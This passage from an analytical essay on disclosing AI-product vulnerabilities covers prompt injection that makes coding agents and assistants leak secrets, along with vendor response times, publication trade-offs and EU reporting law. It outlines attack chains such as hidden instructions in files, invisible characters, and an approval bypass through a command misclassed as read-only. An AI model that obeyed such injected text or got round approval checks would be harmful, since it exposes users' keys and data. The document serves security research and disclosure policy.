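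Careful reporting seems to work at a smaller scale too. Liu and colleagues sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, after checking the claims and confirming that each bug could be reproduced. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and hadn't decided on the rest. In the larger dataset, reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had about 2.3 times the odds of being valid, while AI help with writing the report made no clear difference.

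These methods only partly apply to AI-integrated products. Outsiders can't patch Copilot or Gemini because the code is private, so the vendor has to supply the engineers.

Two of the more thorough fixes by AI vendors were also small. Anthropic stopped web_fetch from following links in fetched pages, and OpenAI removed a sandbox's permission to open pop-ups. Neither company has said how it decided, but each change affected one feature and probably needed agreement from only a few teams, and most users would hardly have noticed the loss. In the model's terms, R and L were both low. Both would be much higher for a fix that kept strangers' emails from influencing what an assistant does.

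## Deciding when to publish an unfixed flaw

If fixing a flaw would mean losing a valuable feature, the researcher who reported it may wait a long time for the vendor to act. Staying quiet in the meantime protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaw, which took about two months in the case of the code editor Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025) describes how text in a source file could make the editor's agent send a developer's secrets to a stranger. Rehberger reported this on 30 May 2025, and Windsurf acknowledged the report but then stopped answering. On 1 August, weeks before Rehberger published his account, HiddenLayer (2025), which sells AI security products, reported much the same attack, and nobody knows whether criminals had found it too.

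### Four choices

| Choice | Who gains protection | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the deadline | All users, if the fix arrives before anyone else finds the flaw | Users who would have taken precautions if they had known |
| Involve a coordinator | Users of every affected product, if the coordinator gets the vendors to act | The same users while the coordinator works |
| Publish the risk without details | Users who can turn off a feature or stop using the product | Users who miss the warning, since attackers now know where to look |
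| Publish in full | Users who act on the advice, and developers who check their own products | Everyone else until the fix arrives |

An extension makes most sense when the vendor can say what remains to be done, and a vendor that doesn't answer gives no such reason to wait. Tenable (2025) agreed on 31 July 2025 to delay publishing a flaw in a Google product because Google hadn't yet verified its fix. Google verified the fix two days later and had it in production by 11 August, before Tenable's new publication date of 3 September.

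A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center may know whom to contact at the vendor, and can deal with several vendors at once. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch, but it can't force anyone to write one. A bounty platform is a poor substitute for a coordinator because it works for the vendor.

Researchers can warn the public about a flaw very early without publishing the details. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details. Rehberger withheld less when he described a ChatGPT flaw in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He left out the text of the attack because OpenAI hadn't confirmed a fix, but he named the approved site through which the data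 escaped. The wording of an injection is usually easy to work out, so a skilled attacker could probably have reconstructed the attack. Leaving out the site would have protected users better but made the warning harder for outsiders to check.

When a vendor ships a partial fix, the researcher can publish the part of the flaw that was fixed and keep the remaining variant private under a new deadline. The announcement should say that the fix is partial, or users will think they are safe.

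A vendor that declines a report has a weaker claim to secrecy, because if the behaviour is harmless, describing it should do no damage. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report on its coding agent Codex as "Not Applicable" on the day he sent it, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. The flaw was in an optional list of approved sites, which included one where anyone could rent a server. Developers who knew about it could protect themselves by writing their own list. Researchers still need to check the programme's terms before publishing, because they could lose their safe harbour if they break them.

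A rough calculation shows what full publication has to achieve. Suppose that attackers already know the flaw, and that without publication the vendor would fix it in T weeks. Publication multiplies the weekly number of attacks by k, leads a share p of users to protect themselves, and brings the fix forward to t weeks from now. It reduces the total harm if

k × (1 − p) × t < T

If attacks increase fivefold and a fifth of users take precautions, the left side is 4t, so a fix that would have taken 28 weeks must arrive in under seven. If no attacker knows the flaw yet, publication can only add attacks in the short run, and the case for publishing depends on how soon somebody else is likely to find it. The share of users who take precautions, p, also varies between products. A company can block a program on its own computers, but users of a hosted assistant may only be able to disconnect their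 mailbox.

### Rehberger's August 2025 series

In August 2025 Rehberger published a post almost every day, mostly about coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) gives one of his aims as exposing unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action". Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, the last of which demonstrates a self-spreading AI virus. For 20 of the others, Rehberger's posts and the vendors' own records show how things stood at publication:

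| Status at publication | Posts | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | Amp Code (3), Amazon Q Developer (3), Cursor, GitHub Copilot, AWS Kiro, Anthropic's filesystem server for MCP |
| No confirmed fix | 10 | Devin (3), Google Jules (3), Windsurf (2), ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex |

The count leaves out eight posts on OpenHands, Windsurf, Claude Code, Manus, Cline and research agents, so the split for the whole series may differ. The "fixed" category also doesn't distinguish fixes that removed the root cause from those that didn't.

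Vendors responded in different ways to the flaws they left unfixed. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's reports in April, then didn't answer his questions for more than 120 days. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* advises users to keep sensitive data away from Devin and watch what it does. Google closed one of the reports on its coding agent Jules because its team was already tracking the issue (Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*), but wouldn't say when it expected a fix.

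Another Jules flaw involved the invisible characters that FireTail later used against Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says Google accepted the underlying problem as a valid bug in February 2024. The attack still worked 18 months later, and Google declined FireTail's report the following month.

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviews the first 15 posts and concludes that the unfixed flaws were mostly ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful. That explanation fits Devin, whose customers want it to browse the web and run programs unsupervised, but not all of the flaws in Jules. One of the Jules leaks went through an image address. Rehberger says in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* that this is easy to fix, and few people need a coding agent to load a stranger's pictures.

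The series may have led some vendors to act sooner, but the dates don't prove it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released its fixes before the posts about them appeared, and might have done so anyway. Publication also didn't stop the same mistakes from recurring. Google later released its own code editor, Antigravity, and Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports flaws in it that researchers already knew from Windsurf.

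### Mindgard and Cursor

Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security testing, published full details of a flaw in Cursor on 14 July 2026. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a fault in ordinary code that an attacker can exploit without prompt injection. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor searched several places, including the project's own folder, for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. If a stranger had put a program with Git's file name in that folder, Cursor ran it without the developer's approval.

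| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's security address |
| 15 January 2026 | After a public appeal for a contact, Cursor's security chief blames a failed automation and invites Mindgard to a private bounty programme on HackerOne |
| 16 January | The programme closes the report as "Informative" and out of scope, then reopens it after reproducing the flaw |
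| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| February to April | Mindgard asks for news four times and learns nothing from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes |
| August | Cursor confirms a fix and tells users which version they need |

Mindgard gave users two ways to protect themselves. Companies could block the program from running in project folders, and individuals could open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated virtual machine. Publishing the flaw also gave attackers everything they needed, because it takes only one sentence to explain. Warning users without revealing the flaw would have been difficult, since any useful advice had to mention the file name or the folder.

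Cursor replied in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to let into their workspace, so attacks that depend on malicious material already being there generally fall outside its bounty programme. The company also pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode, and admitted that it had been slow to answer.

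Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) objects that developers open unfamiliar projects every day to inspect them and don't expect that to run anything. It adds that Workspace Trust is off by default and disables Cursor's AI features when it restricts a project. Mindgard's argument is stronger, because customers can take responsibility only for a choice the product shows them, and Cursor showed them none. Several other Git tools had already fixed the same mistake.

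The eventual fix was also a root-cause fix. Cursor now finds Git at a checked location and rejects any copy inside the open project, including one planted by a stranger. Users don't seem to have lost anything, so the seven-month delay is hard to justify. Severity doesn't explain the delay either. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) describes another Cursor flaw, with a CVSS score of 8.8, that the company patched within two days. The Git flaw later received the same score.

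Publication may not have produced the fix. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a customer says the press quoted a Cursor spokesperson as dating the fix to 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. If that date is right, Mindgard's warning to HackerOne six weeks earlier may have been enough. In its own post, Mindgard still called the flaw unpatched in the latest version it had tested. A researcher about to publish should therefore tell the vendor the exact date beforehand and test the newest version on that day.

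### Bargury's case against private reporting

Mindgard and Rehberger both reported privately first. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security firm Zenity, thinks this is often the wrong way to handle prompt injection. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that a vendor can't fix prompt injection, and that blocking one reported prompt does little for users because another will work, often on the same day. When the vendor calls the flaw "fixed", customers believe they are safer than they are.

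Bargury would treat successful attack prompts like malware. Security teams share new malware as quickly as possible so that others can look for it. They don't report each virus privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, because any general-purpose computer can run harmful programs. Bargury also thinks public examples show customers how much risk a vendor has accepted in return for a more powerful agent.

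Bargury's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it accepts private reports about an agent's architecture, where vendors can make risky choices without noticing. Under this rule, a researcher could immediately publish a new wording that gets past Gemini's content filter, but should tell Google first after discovering that Gemini infers consent from a conversation.

A researcher may not know at first which kind of flaw they have found. Rehberger's attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, began with an instruction in a source file. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that the assistant asked for approval before running most commands but not those it classed as read-only, and one of these could start other programs. AWS apparently reclassified that command 13 days after the report. If Rehberger had treated the flaw as just another injection and published the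 prompt right away, about a million users would have faced a working attack during those days.

The comparison with malware also fails when defenders want to share what they've found. Bargury notes that they publish a virus's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file but can't infect anyone. A prompt has no useful equivalent, because changing one word changes the hash, and publishing the text gives attackers something they can use.

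Private reports do protect some people. Google retrains its filters on reported attacks, and old attacks now rarely work on its newer models. That is a reason to report new attack prompts to the vendor, but not to keep quiet about them for months. Bargury's most convincing point is about how vendors use the word "fixed". A vendor that has only retrained a filter could say so and give the attack success rate before and after retraining.

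### What users hear after a fix

Vendors often tell customers nothing about fixes made on the vendors' own servers, but customers may still need to delete instructions that an attacker planted in an assistant's memory, replace passwords, or search their records for signs of a leak. To do this, they need to know when the flaw existed, what data it exposed, and whether the vendor looked for real attacks.

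Microsoft has gone further than most vendors in disclosing flaws. Since June 2024 it has issued CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, including one for EchoLeak. It also issued one for the attacks on Copilot's memory and page previews that Rehberger presented at DEF CON. According to a summary on daily.dev, that entry, CVE-2026-24299, covers the whole set of flaws across two products. When one CVE covers so many flaws, customers can tell that something was wrong but not which link in the attack chain Microsoft removed.

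In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security researcher, and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that text in a proposed code change, an issue or a comment could make three companies' coding agents on GitHub reveal access keys. The Register reported that all three companies had paid a bounty but none had issued a CVE or public advisory.

| Product | Bounty | CVE | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
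| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | Not known | Yes, from Microsoft | The CVE entry |
| Claude Code Security Review (2026) | $100 | No | A warning in the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (2026) | $1,337 | No | None |
| GitHub Copilot agent (2026) | $500 | No | None |
| Amazon Q Developer (2025) | None; AWS had no public bounty programme | No | A bulletin, about seven weeks after Rehberger's post |
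| Cursor (2026) | None; out of scope | Yes, from VulnCheck | A forum post |

Microsoft owns GitHub, so one company appears at both ends of this comparison. The missing notices matter more for some coding agents than for a purely hosted assistant, because developers often pin the version of a tool that their automated jobs use and have no reason to change it without a notice.

AWS asked Rehberger to wait four weeks so that it could assign a CVE for the Amazon Q flaw, then decided against one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger didn't understand the reason, since his attack needed only a malicious file in a project. He published in August. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from 7 October, opens by acknowledging his posts. Publication therefore probably helped users get an official notice, even though the fix already existed.

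The bulletin lists version 0.1.42 of Kiro, Amazon's code editor, as both affected and fixed. It also says that the new approval step applies in Kiro's supervised mode, which implies that people who let the agent run by itself don't get it. AWS has since become more open. Its *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) announced two later flaws in the software behind Amazon Q, with CVE entries and a fixed version.

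Vendors also lose customers over poor notices. The Cursor user who asked for an advisory said their company's security team had paused use of the product because it could find no official statement of which version was safe. The CVE came from an outside firm, VulnCheck, and its *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) didn't show which version was safe either, since it names one affected version and no fixed one. Cursor eventually confirmed in the forum that the code had changed and accepted the criticism of its communication.

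### What the law requires

In the European Union, vendors no longer have complete freedom over when to speak. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of hardware and software, applies to companies anywhere that sell covered products in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest follows on 11 December 2027. Two older laws cover some of what it leaves out:

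| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting (since September 2026) | Reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw, or a severe security incident | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72, send a final report later, and inform affected users |
| Cyber Resilience Act, handling (from December 2027) | Any vulnerability in a covered product | Remediate it without delay, test regularly, publish information about fixed flaws, and run a coordinated disclosure policy |
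| NIS2 Directive, through national laws | A significant incident at a covered company, such as a cloud provider | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72, and report fully within a month |
| General Data Protection Regulation | A breach of personal data | Tell the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely, and tell the people affected if the risk is high |

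A researcher's demonstration on their own accounts doesn't trigger the reporting duty in the first row, so a vendor wouldn't have to report a flaw like ReLeak, which has no known victims. The duty also depends on the vendor having evidence, and it may have little evidence of a leak through its own servers unless somebody looks for it.

Whether the Act covers cloud-hosted AI depends on how the vendor delivers it. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software that people install. It also covers remote data processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for its design. Cursor's editor and an assistant's phone app are clearly covered, and the vendor's servers that generate the app's answers probably count as part of the app. An assistant that people use only through a website generally falls outside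 the Act, though NIS2 may apply to the company that runs it. The same flaw on the same server could therefore come under different rules depending on whether the vendor also offers an app.

None of these laws explicitly requires a root-cause fix. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because its handling rules require manufacturers to "address and remediate" vulnerabilities in relation to the risks they pose. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, so a customer could argue that if the attack still works with a reworded email, the weakness is still there and the vendor hasn't remediated it. The vendor could answer that a better filter is proportionate to the risk, especially if no complete remedy exists. No court has decided this, and the duty doesn't apply for another year.

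The Act's design rules may put more pressure on vendors than its patching rules. From December 2027, manufacturers must limit a product's attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can reach it, and reduce the damage that an incident can do. Channel restrictions and designs like CaMeL do this, although the Act doesn't prescribe any particular design. The Act covers root causes in one place, the final report on a severe incident, which must give the likely threat or root cause. A vendor could meet this reporting duty by naming the cause and describing the filter it had added, without fixing the cause.
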